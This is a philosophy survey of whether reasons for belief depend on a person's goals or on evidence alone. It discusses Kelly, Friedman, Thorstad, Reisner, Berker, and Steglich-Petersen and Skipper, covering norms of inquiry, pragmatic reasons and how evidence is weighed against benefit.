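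Kelly could say that the principle about means belongs to instrumental rationality and the principle about evidence to epistemic rationality. Their conflict would then be a familiar one between different kinds of norm, as when a polite answer would be dishonest. Friedman rejects this solution because she thinks norms that guide people towards knowledge are epistemic, even if they are also instrumental. She finds it parochial for epistemologists to study what people should do with information that happens to reach them but ignore how people should get the information they want. She also asks why anyone should follow norms of belief if they are not norms of inquiry.

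Friedman's tentative solution is to give up the general permission to believe what one's evidence supports. She admits that this has a drawback. For example, a diner might listen to the next table when she ought to be working out her share of the bill, and learn that someone there had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. The diner knows this, and her belief seems perfectly justified, but Friedman has to say that forming it was an epistemic mistake.

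Thorstad replies in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that norms of inquiry and norms of belief concern different questions. In one example, Holmes is interviewing a murder witness when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. He ought to attend to the witness. But if he watches the bird instead and gets decisive evidence about why it is flying that way, his belief about the bird is rational, although his inquiry was not. Thorstad treats a case like Firth's scientist in the same way. A laboratory head may be inquiring rationally if she ignores signs that her employees dislike her so that she can keep making discoveries, but if she believes that they love her, that belief is irrational.

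People already make this distinction when they judge decisions. A lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a current and immediately decides to save the nearest, though she could have seen that another was in more danger. Thorstad says she was right to decide so quickly, even though she ought to have chosen the other swimmer. Thorstad's later work extends similar thinking to the shortcuts people use in inquiry. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad argues there that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first estimate, is sometimes rational for people with limited information and few opportunities to gather more.

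Friedman anticipates part of this reply. She grants that her principle about means restricts forming beliefs but not having them, though she finds it uncomfortable to say that someone may have a belief that she may not form. It isn't clear that this is a problem. A guest who has been drinking can be welcome at a party even though she may not drive there. The things that distract Friedman from counting, looking around and working things out, are activities. If a car horn sounds and she can't help believing that a car is nearby, she hasn't broken any norm of inquiry. Haziza's *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic* also argues that the two kinds of norm can be reconciled.

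Friedman's argument raises a problem for Kelly's definition of epistemic rationality, because nobody can form every belief that their evidence strongly supports. Kelly can avoid this problem by accepting Worsnip's suggestion that evidence requires belief only about questions a person is considering. A person's goals can then determine whether she considers the question about Shanghai, while her evidence determines what she should think if she does.

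If Friedman's own proposal is right, Kelly's division is mistaken. She suggests that people are permitted to believe what their evidence supports when doing so serves their inquiries in the right way, so what they may believe depends partly on what they are trying to find out. Kelly's examples count against this, because someone who stumbles on good evidence about Russell's handedness seems free to believe what it supports without having asked the question. Friedman leaves the details for later work, and she might find a way to allow such beliefs when they don't interrupt an inquiry.

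Thorstad accepts Kelly's hybrid and later strengthens its instrumental half. Kelly allows that people can have epistemic as well as practical reasons to inquire. They might look up tomorrow's weather to have true beliefs about it, or to decide what to wear. Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, argues that what a person ought to investigate depends on all her reasons together, and that no separate epistemic "ought" applies to inquiry. Someone reading a philosophy book who notices smoke outside the window should go and look, even if she would learn more by reading on. A detective who goes home each evening to be with her family could gather more evidence by staying late, but nobody would say she is acting irrationally. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, also holds that norms of inquiry are practical.

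Other philosophers object that people criticise one another for gathering evidence badly, much as they do for holding unsupported beliefs. A man might read only one newspaper and be confident of everything in it. If he knows that the paper is one-sided, he should be less confident, so his fault lies in how he responds to his evidence. If he has no idea that it is, his beliefs may fit his evidence perfectly. Critics can still blame him for not checking, but the seriousness of this fault seems to depend on what he uses the beliefs for. He has much more reason to check if he sits on a jury than if he only wants something to talk about.

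## Whether the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it

A person's goals give her reasons to investigate some questions and leave others alone. Some philosophers think the benefits of a belief can also be reasons for the belief itself. On their view, an athlete has a reason to believe she will win if believing it would make her run faster. This view is called pragmatism about reasons. It conflicts with evidentialism about reasons, the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief.

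This dispute is separate from the one about instrumentalism. Someone can agree with Kelly that evidence about Russell's handedness gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals, and still think the benefits of a belief are another kind of reason to hold it. An instrumentalist who thinks reasons for belief come only from the goal of truth can deny that running faster is a reason for the athlete to believe anything.

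In *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, Leary distinguishes three positions about which considerations bear on what a person really ought to believe. They differ on two examples. In one, Lily counts 100 roses in a garden, but knowing the number would do nobody any good. In the other, believing in an afterlife would relieve someone's crippling anxiety.

| Position | Is Lily's count a reason to believe there are 100 roses? | Is relief from anxiety a reason to believe in an afterlife? |
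|---|---|---|
| Alethism | Yes | No |
| Robust pragmatism | No | Yes |
| Pluralist pragmatism | Yes | Yes |

Alethism is slightly broader than evidentialism. An alethist can say, for example, that the fact that more evidence will arrive soon is a reason to withhold judgement, although it isn't evidence for or against the proposition. Robust pragmatists accept Lily's count as a reason only for people who would benefit from knowing the number, such as someone who plans to sell the roses. Kelly's objection to instrumentalism therefore applies to them too, since they have to say that the evidence about Russell gives an indifferent person no reason to believe anything. Pluralists avoid this objection, because they need to show only that benefits count in addition to evidence.

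### Kelly's argument from basing

The expected benefits of an action bear on whether it is rational. Beliefs have expected benefits too, and in his 2002 paper, Kelly asks why these shouldn't bear on whether a belief is rational. One suggestion is that people can't control what they believe. Kelly is much better off at his present height than he would be if he were two feet shorter, but nobody thinks it is more rational for him to be this tall, presumably because he has no control over his height.

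The trouble with this suggestion is that people do have some control over their beliefs. Pascal advised unbelievers to live as believers do until belief came. Kelly suspects that many people exercise partly because, if they were overweight, they would find it hard not to believe that they were. So he relies instead on basing, which is the relation between a belief or action and the reason for which someone holds it or does it. His argument has three steps:

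1. A consideration can make a belief rational only if the person bases the belief on it.
2. People can't base a belief on the benefits of holding it.
3. So the benefits of holding a belief can't make it rational.

To support the first step, Kelly imagines having strong evidence that today will be a bad day but believing it only because of his gloomy temperament. His belief would be irrational despite the evidence, because the evidence isn't why he holds it. It also isn't enough for the evidence to help cause the belief. Suppose the evidence leads him to consult his horoscope in the hope of better news. The horoscope predicts a bad day, and he forgets the evidence and trusts the horoscope. He wouldn't have the belief without the evidence, but he bases it on the horoscope.

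Kelly has no full account of basing, but he offers a test that asks what would make the person give up the belief. He imagines hearing that Smith has won the lottery, driving over to ask for money, and finding that Smith lives in a mansion and has been rich all along. When Smith tells him that the lottery story is false, Kelly still believes that Smith is rich. He bases this belief on what he saw, even though the story led him to it.

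Kelly then applies the test to an agnostic who decides that she would be better off believing in God. She immerses herself in religious ritual, seeks out believers and avoids unbelievers, and in time becomes convinced that God exists. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. Seeing that her belief has become a liability doesn't make her stop believing, though she might start training herself out of it. If the despot had seized power while she was still an agnostic, she would have stopped training herself to believe. So she bases her training, but not her belief, on the benefits of believing.

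The test gives the same result in Feldman's example, where a man is offered a bribe to believe that his office lights are on and earns it by going there and turning them on. He will still believe that the lights are on if the offer lapses as he presses the switch, but he will stop believing it if the bulbs fail, even if this costs him the money. The bribe is his reason for going to the office, and what he sees there is his reason for the belief.

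Benefits influence beliefs indirectly, through actions such as going to church, but Kelly denies that this indirectness explains why benefits fail to make beliefs rational. A parent can get a child into a good university only indirectly, by saving money and helping with schoolwork for years, but the child's welfare still makes it rational for the parent to do so.

Wishful thinking doesn't refute the second step if Kelly is right that a wishful thinker believes something because things would be better if it were true, not because things would be better if she believed it. A woman who believes that her missing son is alive because she badly wants him to be isn't thinking about the advantages of believing it.

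Kelly is less sure why people can't base beliefs on benefits. He hypothesizes that this inability is part of what makes a state a belief rather than an action. He also admits that his argument doesn't prove that benefits can't make beliefs rational, but he thinks it shifts the burden of proof to those who say benefits can.

### Objections to the argument

Asking what would make someone give up a state may be a misleading test of their reasons for it when the state is hard to get rid of. Suppose a sailor gets a tattoo to please his girlfriend, and she leaves him. He still has the tattoo, but this doesn't show that pleasing her was never a reason to have one. A pragmatist could say that the agnostic's belief was similarly worth having for its benefits, and that it outlasts them because beliefs are hard to shed. But beliefs are not as hard to shed as tattoos. If the agnostic learned that the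 miracles that convinced her were staged, she might stop believing at once. Kelly can point out that evidence can end her belief this easily, while a change in its benefits can't.

A more serious difficulty is that Kelly's conclusion is about what can make a belief rational, whereas evidentialism is about what can be a reason for it. In an example from Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions*, Nate loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him at home. This seems to be a reason for him to go home. But he can't go home for that reason, since finding out about the party would spoil the surprise. A pragmatist could say that benefits are likewise reasons for belief even if nobody can believe anything because of them. An evidentialist might answer that Nate's problem comes from his unusual situation. People often go home because a party is waiting for them, but if Kelly is right, nobody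 can ever believe something because of its benefits.

Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, counts Kelly's paper among those that argue from what people can believe to what they have reason to believe. Reisner objects that no natural sense of "can" makes such arguments work:

- If it means being able to believe something at will, there are no reasons for belief at all, since evidentialists who argue this way assume that nobody can do this.
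- If it means what a person's psychology allows in the circumstances, someone whose mind is closed to the evidence has no reason to follow it.
- If it means what is physically possible, hypnosis or a knock on the head could produce almost any belief, so the argument doesn't rule out benefits as reasons.

This is a good objection to the simple argument from control, but Kelly doesn't accept that argument either, since he agrees that people can train themselves to believe things. His claim is about what kind of state belief is. A stubborn doctor may be unable to respond to an X-ray that contradicts her guess, but belief is still the kind of state that people can base on X-rays. The objection shows how much Kelly relies on the claim that belief, by its nature, can't be based on its benefits, which he offers only as a hypothesis.

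Nishi Shah and Pamela Hieronymi have given arguments that might support evidentialism, the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief. According to Reisner, they start from how people reason. Someone deciding whether to believe that kale is healthier than suet thinks about kale and suet, not about the belief. Reisner replies that people also reason in other ways. A dying man might think that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate and conclude that he will be reincarnated. Reisner argues that to dismiss this reasoning, evidentialists have to assume that reasoning from evidence has a special authority over belief, which is what they set out to prove.

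If the dying man can't bear the thought of obliteration, he may well be basing his belief in reincarnation on its benefits. If so, Kelly's second step is false, but it doesn't follow that the belief is rational, because people can base beliefs on bad grounds. Kelly mentions someone who concludes from a long run of green emeralds that the next one won't be green. This person bases the belief on the earlier emeralds, but they don't make it rational. The dying man's conclusion is easy to sympathise with, but it is hard to believe that he has found a reason to think he will be reincarnated.

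### Fear, regret and desire

Kelly thinks other attitudes resemble belief in this respect. Suppose he has missed a chance to meet a famous person. He might regret this because he wanted to ask a question that only she could answer, or because the meeting would have made him more entertaining at parties. Suppose he also keeps missing opportunities because he never regrets missing them. Regret would then benefit him, and his girlfriend might try to make him feel it. She would describe what he has lost, because he can't regret missing the meeting on the grounds that regretting it would be good for him.

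Desires work in the same way, as an example from Derek Parfit shows. Someone has an important interview in the morning and badly wants to fall asleep, but wanting it keeps him awake. He would be better off without the desire, but this doesn't give him a reason to think that sleep is less worth having. People can, however, acquire new reasons for a desire. Some weight-loss programmes have members agree to forfeit money to a political group they dislike if they don't lose weight. This is like turning on the office lights, since it gives members a genuine further reason to want to lose weight.

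Kelly makes an exception for supposing. If planners can avoid disaster only by preparing for an unlikely flood, they might suppose that it will happen. Whether supposing this is rational depends on its results, but the planners don't have to believe it. The athlete might likewise get some of the benefits of optimism by planning her race on the supposition that she can win.

Worsnip, drawing on Christopher Howard and Leary, uses fittingness to explain what these attitudes have in common. Evidence bears on whether a proposition merits belief, just as a tiger's bared teeth bear on whether it merits fear. Evidence is relevant whether a proposition merits belief by being true or by being supported by the evidence.

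J. Adam Carter defends a rival view, on which beliefs are more like shots in basketball. We can judge a shot by whether it achieves its aim of going in and how skilfully the player took it, even if the player had no reason to take it. Carter thinks that we can likewise judge how well a belief achieves its aim of truth without implying that anyone has a reason to hold it. Worsnip replies that a proposition can merit belief, whereas a ball doesn't merit being thrown through a hoop. While almost any activity has standards of success, standards of fittingness apply only to responses that an object can merit, and Worsnip thinks that standards of fittingness always provide reasons.

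The appeal to fittingness explains how evidence could give reasons to people who don't care about the truth, but it doesn't refute pragmatism about reasons. If tigers attack people who are afraid, this arguably counts against being afraid, even though it doesn't make tigers less dangerous. Worsnip leaves open whether the benefits of a belief are reasons to hold it that have nothing to do with fittingness. Leary, who worked with Howard on fittingness, thinks there are practical reasons for belief as well as epistemic ones.

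### The consequentialist mistake

Kelly calls it "the Consequentialist Mistake" to judge whether an attitude is rational by the expected results of having it. He finds the mistake in some Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it irrational to desire great wealth or political power because people who want such things are likely to be disappointed. Kelly answers with the example of wanting to be a professor at Oxford. The chance to learn a great deal there is a reason to want the job, and having to leave one's friends may be a reason not to want it. But the likelihood of disappointment isn't a reason not to want it, although it may be a reason to try to get rid of the desire.

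A more recent example is the betting argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. The two credences of 0.6 about Russell's handedness would lead someone to pay $1.20 for two bets that together return $1, and defenders of the argument infer from such losses that the credences are irrational. Kelly agrees with Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who objected that the argument confuses the rationality of a belief with the effects of holding it. If an eccentric gave $100 to anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability, those credences would be profitable, but they would fit together no better than before.

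Defenders of the argument can reply that the loss is only a symptom of her irrationality. The two bets together amount to a certain $1, which she values at $1.20 when it comes in two parts and at $1 when it comes in one. They can say that she is irrational because she values the same thing in two ways, which would be a fault even if she never met a bookmaker. On this reading, the argument doesn't commit the consequentialist mistake. But its defenders then need to explain why her credences should correspond to her valuations of bets, and the amount she would lose doesn't help to explain that.

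Kelly makes a similar criticism of an argument about preferences. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and will pay $1 to exchange anything for something she prefers. If she starts with z, she will pay to get y, then x, then z again, ending up with what she started with and $3 poorer. Kelly agrees that such preferences may be irrational but denies that her loss shows this. Preferring that a child not have a terminal disease can also leave someone worse off, since it causes great anguish if the child turns out to have one, and nobody thinks this makes the preference irrational.

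Kelly's last example comes from the historian Gerald Holton, who describes how some scientists kept believing favoured theories despite strong evidence against them. Holton names Einstein, Max Planck and Robert Millikan as especially good at this "suspension of disbelief", which Holton thinks is sometimes essential to scientific progress and defends as rational. But Kelly thinks that if Holton is right about the history, science sometimes advances best when scientists are less than fully rational. Someone who clings to a political theory in the same way is irrational, and a scientist's stubbornness, even when useful, doesn't improve the evidence for the scientist's theory. A scientist could also keep working on a theory without believing it, much as planners can prepare for a flood they don't expect.

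Pragmatists can agree that the stubborn scientist's belief is epistemically irrational and still say that its contribution to science is a reason to hold it. To reject that claim too, Kelly needs his argument about basing.

### Rinard, Leary and Reisner

Susanna Rinard argues that the rules that apply to action also apply to belief. People decide whether to move to another city by considering everything that would follow from moving, and Rinard thinks they should decide what to believe in the same way. Leary classes Rinard as a robust pragmatist. An attraction of the view is that it leaves a person with only one question about how to live, to which all her reasons are relevant. Miriam McCormick argues along similar lines. As Reisner explains, McCormick sees no principled reason why direct reasoning about whether something is true should matter more to the norms of belief than the indirect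 ways people shape their beliefs, such as going to church.

However, if Kelly and Worsnip are right, people also have reasons for fear, regret and desire that don't depend on the benefits of having these attitudes. If attitudes in general are exempt from the rules for action, exempting belief looks less like special treatment. A robust pragmatist could apply those rules to all attitudes, but would then have to say that a tiger's teeth are no reason for fear if fear would do the person no good.

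Leary doesn't face this problem, because a pluralist can say that both the tiger's teeth and the dangers of fear count. In one of Leary's examples, she has toured Dubrovnik and seen where *Game of Thrones* was filmed, but a demon will torture her and her loved ones if she believes it was filmed there. Leary thinks that, all things considered, she ought not to believe it, even though she has decisive evidence for it. An evidentialist can say that she has an excellent reason only to make herself lose the belief, by hypnosis if necessary. Pluralists also have to explain how to reach an overall verdict when evidence and benefits conflict.

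If both kinds of consideration can be reasons for the same belief, pluralists need some way to tell them apart. Leary suggests that they differ in what makes them reasons. She considers, but doesn't endorse, the view that a consideration is an epistemic reason for a response if responding on that basis would show a commitment to believing the truth and avoiding error about the matter. Someone who believes there are 100 roses because Lily counted them shows this commitment, but someone who believes in an afterlife to calm her nerves doesn't.

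Reisner argues for practical reasons with a game. A scanner reads a player's mind to find out what number she believes will appear on a screen, and a computer then displays a number according to these rules:

- If she believes it will be a positive number n, it will be n/2 + 1.
- If she believes it will be zero or a negative number n, it will be n/2 − 1.
- If she has no definite belief, it will be 16.

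The player knows the rules. If she believes the number that appears will be 28, it will be 15, and if she believes it will be 15, it will be 8.5. The only beliefs that make themselves true are that it will be 2 and that it will be −2. She can't avoid the problem by suspending judgement, because she will then realise that 16 is about to appear, and if she believes that, the number will be 9.

Before the player forms a belief, she has no evidence that favours either 2 or −2 over the other. But every other option goes against what she knows, so Reisner concludes that she is required to believe one of the two. If so, evidence for a proposition isn't the only kind of reason to believe it. An alethist can accept this, since the reason for holding either belief is that it would be true. But Reisner adds a prize for believing that the number will be −2. The player can win it without giving up any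 accuracy, so the prize seems to be a reason to believe −2 rather than 2.

An evidentialist can say that the prize is a reason only to try to acquire the belief. Suppose the player comes to believe that the number will be −2, and the organisers then withdraw the prize. She has no cause to change her mind, because she knows that −2 is about to appear. By Kelly's test, she doesn't base her belief on the prize. In another of Reisner's versions, she already believes the number will be 2 when she hears about the prize, and then switches to −2. If she could switch just because of the prize, and would switch back if the prize were moved to 2, then by Kelly's test she would seem to base her belief on its benefits. Reisner assumes for the sake of argument that she can respond to the prize in this way, but Kelly denies that she can.

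Even if Reisner is right about the prize, the game shows only that benefits can decide between beliefs that are equally good as far as truth is concerned. The overconfident athlete isn't in this position, because her belief would probably be false. To show that benefits can count in favour of believing something against the evidence, Reisner imagines a demon who will cause a catastrophe unless a woman believes something that all her evidence counts against. Evidentialists usually say that she has a reason to cause herself to believe it, or to want to believe it. But Reisner adds that she already has the belief, that she has no desire to have it, and that the demon will ignore it if she does anything to bring it about. She prevents the catastrophe, yet the evidentialist can't say that she has done, wanted or believed anything she had reason to. Reisner finds this hard to accept.

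The evidentialist can say it is very good that she has the belief without saying she had a reason to have it. Suppose the demon would spare the world only if she were over six feet tall, and she is. We would be very glad of her height, but we wouldn't say that she had conformed to a reason to be tall. Reisner could reply that height is the wrong comparison, because people have beliefs for reasons and nobody is tall for a reason. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe is a reason for belief. People have fears for reasons too, and if the demon had demanded that she fear a kitten, it would be odd to say that the kitten was now something to be afraid of. Pluralists can agree that the kitten doesn't merit fear and still insist that she ought to fear it. The two sides then simply disagree about whether the value of having an attitude can be a reason for it.

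Reisner also draws on ethics. Berislav Marušić discusses people who make promises despite evidence that they won't keep them. In Reisner's version, two social statisticians marry and promise to stay together for life, knowing that divorce is common among people like them. If they can't make the promise sincerely without believing that they will keep it, their reason to promise also seems to be a reason to believe something against their evidence. But perhaps a sincere promise requires only that they firmly intend to keep it. Whether the marriage lasts also depends partly on them, so their position differs from that of a bookmaker estimating their chances.

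Sarah Stroud argues that friendship involves giving less weight to evidence that a friend has behaved badly. A good friend does seem slower to believe an accusation. But part of what we admire is that the friend looks harder for an innocent explanation, and an evidentialist can agree that friendship gives people reasons to do this. Stroud needs cases in which the evidence is already clear and a good friend would still not believe the accusation. A friend in that position could instead stay loyal by forgiving what happened, which might be more honest than denying it.

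### What instrumentalists say about basing

In *Basing Beliefs on Epistemic Reasons* (*Philosophical Issues*, 2025), McGrath argues that instrumentalists, who think that having an epistemic reason takes a suitable goal as well as evidence, also do a poor job of accounting for how people base beliefs on such reasons. People regularly do this, as when someone sees pouring rain and concludes that the picnic will be cancelled, or an estate agent reads a client's financial statements and concludes that the client can't afford a certain house. In such cases the person holds the belief for good reasons, rather than merely having good reasons for it, which may help to explain why the belief is justified.

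The listener raises her hand as a means to asking a question, but the estate agent seems to go straight from the statements to her conclusion. If her reason were of the same kind as the listener's, we would expect her to form the belief as a means to some goal, such as being right about the client's finances. And if she did adopt the belief because it would serve a goal, she would be doing what Kelly thinks nobody can do.

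An instrumentalist could answer, in the spirit of Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, that the estate agent's interest in the truth stays in the background, like a man's aim of staying dry when he takes an umbrella because it is raining.

But Kelly's test separates the two cases. If the man decides that he would enjoy getting wet, he will leave the umbrella at home. If the client dismisses the estate agent and she stops caring what the client can afford, she will still believe that the house is too expensive. An instrumentalist might attribute this to inertia, since people don't usually bother to discard beliefs they no longer need. But if she later happens to hear that the statements were forged, she will stop believing that they show what the client can afford, and will probably give up her conclusion too, even though she still has no interest in the client.

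## Whether evidence and benefit can be weighed against each other

Suppose an athlete's evidence counts against her winning, but believing that she will win would make her run faster. Richard Feldman accepts that there is something she should believe on her evidence and something it would benefit her to believe, but he denies that there is any further fact about what she should believe overall. This view is called the incommensurability thesis.

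Booth (2022), in *Ought to believe, simpliciter*, quotes Feldman's argument against an overall "ought". Feldman ties each kind of "ought" to a value. People morally ought to do whatever produces the most moral value, or enough of it, and the prudential "ought" depends on prudential value in the same way. An overall "ought" would need its own value, but Feldman can't identify one and sees no uniquely correct way to combine the others: "We've disambiguated 'ought' and we can't put the various senses back together again."

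Feldman's thesis goes further than the claim that evidence and benefit have no common scale. Berker (2018) points out in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* that there could be overall verdicts even without one. For example, the rule might be that a person may hold a belief if either her evidence or the belief's benefits would permit it. Feldman has to show that every such rule is wrong, and the lack of a common scale doesn't show that.

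Booth argues that the thesis doesn't fit with another view Feldman has held, that people have epistemic duties and are to blame if they break them without excuse. Suppose a woman's evidence requires her to believe that her brother is a thief, while morality requires her to suspend judgement. If she can suspend judgement without blame, she can break an epistemic duty without blame. If she is to blame whatever she does, that is already an overall verdict about her. A defender of Feldman could reply that she is open to epistemic blame if she suspends judgement and moral blame if she believes, but Booth denies that there is a separate epistemic kind of blame. The argument doesn't work against someone who thinks, as seems plausible, that a person can believe irrationally without breaking a duty.

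Booth lists Kelly as a supporter of the thesis, but Kelly states it in order to examine how instrumentalism would affect it. In his example, a thirsty person wants a milkshake, but the only one available is poisoned. She should leave it because she cares far more about staying alive. Nobody would conclude only that she should drink it from one point of view and leave it from another. If following the evidence is just a means to the goal of truth, a conflict between evidence and benefit is also a conflict between two of a person's goals, and she can settle it by asking which matters more to her. Some goals may be too different to compare, but an instrumentalist has no reason to think that truth is always one of them.

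So anyone convinced by Feldman has a reason to reject instrumentalism. But if it seems obvious that a person should believe a trivial falsehood to save a city, instrumentalists can easily explain why.

### Two friends and two prizes

Berker's argument shows how hard it is for anyone who isn't an instrumentalist to weigh evidence against benefit. A person can believe that the number of books in Berker's office is odd, believe that it isn't, or suspend judgement. Suppose two equally reliable friends count the books, and one reports an odd number and the other an even number. Her evidence is evenly balanced, so she should suspend judgement. Now suppose that nobody has counted, and that she will get $1,000 if she believes the number is odd and $1,000 if she believes it isn't. If benefits are reasons for belief, she may believe either, but she shouldn't suspend judgement, because then she would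 get nothing.

Berker calls the first pattern prohibitive balancing and the second permissive balancing. Reasons for action follow the second, so someone with equally good reasons to spend her money on ice cream and to save it may do either.

The simplest way to combine evidence and benefit is to add up the reasons for each option and choose the option with the highest total. The table gives each friend's report and each $1,000 prize a weight of 10.

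| Case | Believe | Disbelieve | Suspend | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friends disagree | 10 | 10 | 0 | Suspend |
| Prizes for believing and disbelieving | 10 | 10 | 0 | Believe or disbelieve |
| The friends disagree, with prizes for believing and suspending | 20 | 10 | 10 | Suspend |

The first two cases have the same totals but require opposite verdicts, so no rule based only on totals can be right. In the third case, the totals favour belief, but Berker thinks the person should suspend judgement, since she can earn just as much that way without going beyond her evidence.

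Another proposal is that benefits matter only when the evidence is tied. In the third case, both the evidence and the prizes are equal, so under this rule she may believe. Berker also varies the prizes. If believing pays one cent more than suspending, she should still suspend judgement, but if it pays a million dollars more, presumably she should believe. How much more it must pay before she should believe seems to depend on how reliable the two friends are, so the evidence still matters even when it is tied.

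Reisner once suggested the reverse, that benefits settle what to believe when they are very large and evidence settles it otherwise. But suppose the evidence about a proposition is balanced, and a demon threatens disaster if a man believes it. Disbelieving and suspending judgement would both avoid the disaster, so Reisner's rule lets him do either. Without the threat, he should suspend judgement, and it is hard to see how a penalty for believing the proposition could make it all right to disbelieve it.

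A refinement is to weigh the evidence first, give the attitude it best supports a fixed bonus, and then weigh that bonus against the benefits. This gives the right verdict while the evidence is balanced, because suspending judgment gets the bonus. But if the man then gets strong new evidence that the proposition is true, the bonus goes to belief, which the demon's threat rules out. Suspending judgment and disbelieving are then tied, since neither has the bonus. Learning that the proposition is probably true has therefore made it permissible for him to disbelieve it, which Berker rightly finds intolerable.

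Schroeder proposes that balanced evidence creates an extra reason to suspend judgement, so that evidence and benefits can combine in the same way after all. Berker objects that this extra reason would have to outweigh the evidence on either side, however strong that evidence was. The proposal would also count the same evidence twice, since the extra reason comes from the evidence it has to outweigh.

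Berker concludes that it is better to deny that benefits are reasons for belief. On his view, the two prizes are reasons to bring about a certain belief in oneself. Bringing about a belief is an action, so we should expect the prizes to balance as reasons for action do.

Berker also uses the argument against Feldman, who accepts both kinds of reason and says only that they never combine. Feldman must still explain why they balance differently. Berker argues that the nature of epistemic reasons can't alone explain this, because a person who wants to read up on the rules for impeachment has epistemic reasons to visit either of two equally good libraries, and may choose either. But this example isn't decisive, since Thorstad and others would call those reasons practical. And if evidence provides reasons by bearing on whether a proposition merits belief, then balanced evidence permits neither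 belief nor disbelief because it shows that the proposition merits neither.

### Dr. Fisch and the herring

In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons for Belief*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think instrumentalists can solve the problem of weighing evidence against benefit. Their example is Dr. Fisch, an experienced fisherman who believes, on good evidence, that the herring will come early this year. A billionaire offers him $1 million if he comes to believe that they will come late. They point out that denying that money can be a reason for belief doesn't remove the conflict. Even if the offer is only a reason to bring about the belief, Dr. Fisch can't do that and also believe what his evidence supports.

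Their solution starts from how people weigh reasons for action. Suppose a clerk has a 50% chance of a pay rise if he works late and a 99% chance of a pleasant evening with his family if he doesn't. Those figures alone don't tell him what to do, because he also has to consider how much each result matters. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The strength of a reason to take a means depends on how strong the reason is to pursue the aim, and on how likely the means is to achieve it.
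2. Evidence supplies only the likelihood. It makes it probable that a certain belief would achieve the aim of having the truth about the matter.
3. So evidence is only part of a reason for belief. The other part is whatever reason the person has to want the truth about the matter.
4. The billionaire's offer, together with Dr. Fisch's reason to want money, is a complete reason.
5. So he shouldn't compare his evidence with the offer. He should compare the offer with his evidence *and* his reason to want the truth about the herring.

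The simplest way to combine the two factors in step 1 is to multiply them. Suppose the evidence makes an early run 90% likely. Suppose also that a true belief about the run would be worth $100,000 more to Dr. Fisch than having no opinion, and a false one $100,000 less. Believing the herring will come early is then worth 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $100,000, or $80,000. The table also shows what happens if he badly wants to be fisherman of the year and so cares ten times as much about being right.

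| What being right or wrong is worth | Believe "early" | Believe "late" | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 either way | $80,000 | $920,000 | $0 |
| $1 million either way | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the first case he has most reason to believe that the herring will come late, and in the second that they will come early. This calculation combines evidence and benefit easily, though Berker had said they are "like oil and water". Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think the two seem not to combine because people usually take the aim of truth for granted and treat the evidence as if it were the whole reason.

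The account also avoids Berker's problem with the demon. Suppose that, apart from the threat, a true belief is worth 1 to the man and a false one −9. When the evidence is balanced, disbelieving the proposition is worth 0.5 − 4.5 = −4. When the proposition is 80% likely, disbelieving it is worth 0.2 − 7.2 = −7. Suspending judgement is worth 0 in both cases, so better evidence for the proposition makes disbelieving it look worse, as it should. Berker considered adding a second, smaller bonus for suspending judgement when the evidence favours belief, but objected that if the bonuses varied with the strength of the evidence, the two kinds of reason would no longer be separate. An instrumentalist can accept that result because instrumentalism doesn't require them to be separate.

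The explanation of why balanced evidence calls for suspending judgement is weaker, because it works only if a false belief does more harm than a true one does good. If a true belief about the books were worth 1 to someone and a false one −0.5, and her two friends disagreed, believing and disbelieving would each be worth 0.25. She would be free to choose either and wrong to suspend judgement. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper acknowledge that they need to explain why avoiding error matters more than gaining truth, and say that many other theories need to explain it too. But the friends' conflicting reports seem a poor basis for an opinion, no matter how much she values having a true belief.

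Critics may also object that the account lets benefits win too easily. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that making oneself believe something against the evidence usually takes a lot of effort, that one false belief tends to lead to others, and that tampering with one's habits of belief may damage them. But they accept that when none of this applies and the question is sufficiently uninteresting, a few dollars can outweigh the evidence. In Kelly's case, the account implies that even a cent for believing that Russell was right-handed would outweigh the best possible evidence that he was left-handed, because Kelly has no interest in the question. The solution therefore faces the same objection as the instrumentalism it relies on, and Steglich-Petersen and Skipper admit that it won't be much use to staunch opponents of that view.

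### Belief as a game

In *The Game of Belief*, Maguire and Woods (2020) offer a way to reach overall verdicts without making epistemic reasons depend on goals. They compare belief to chess. Suppose a player's best move is to put her knight on a certain square, but someone threatens to punch her on the nose if she does. The standards of chess don't weigh a strong position against a sore nose, and a chess program's rating of the move won't reflect the threat. The player can still decide what to do by asking how much the move would improve her chances of winning and how much winning matters. She should make the move and take the punch in the world championship, but not in a casual game with a friend.

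Maguire and Woods think evidence determines which belief is correct, much as the position on the board determines which move is best, and that benefits don't affect this. They borrow John Rawls's example of a baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike. However much he needs one, the other players will take the request as a joke. But they treat what a person "just plain ought" to believe as a further question, and hold that only practical reasons bear on it directly. Evidence matters to that question when the person has a practical reason to have a correct belief.

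Suppose a person has to cut one of two wires, and her evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building. Someone offers her $50 not to believe this. She ought to believe it anyway, because she needs a correct belief to avoid an explosion, which matters much more than $50. Now suppose instead that she can't affect the wires, and that someone will blow up the building if she has the correct belief. Her evidence is the same, but Maguire and Woods think she now has more reason not to believe what it supports.

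This view has an advantage over instrumentalism, since Kelly's evidence about Russell gives him an epistemic reason whether or not he cares. But that reason has no authority over what he ought to believe overall. Maguire and Woods illustrate the difference with a chess game in which people die whenever someone makes a move, and more people die the better the move is. Even more will die if the player stops. The best moves are still the best by the standards of chess, but the player has no authoritative reason to make them.

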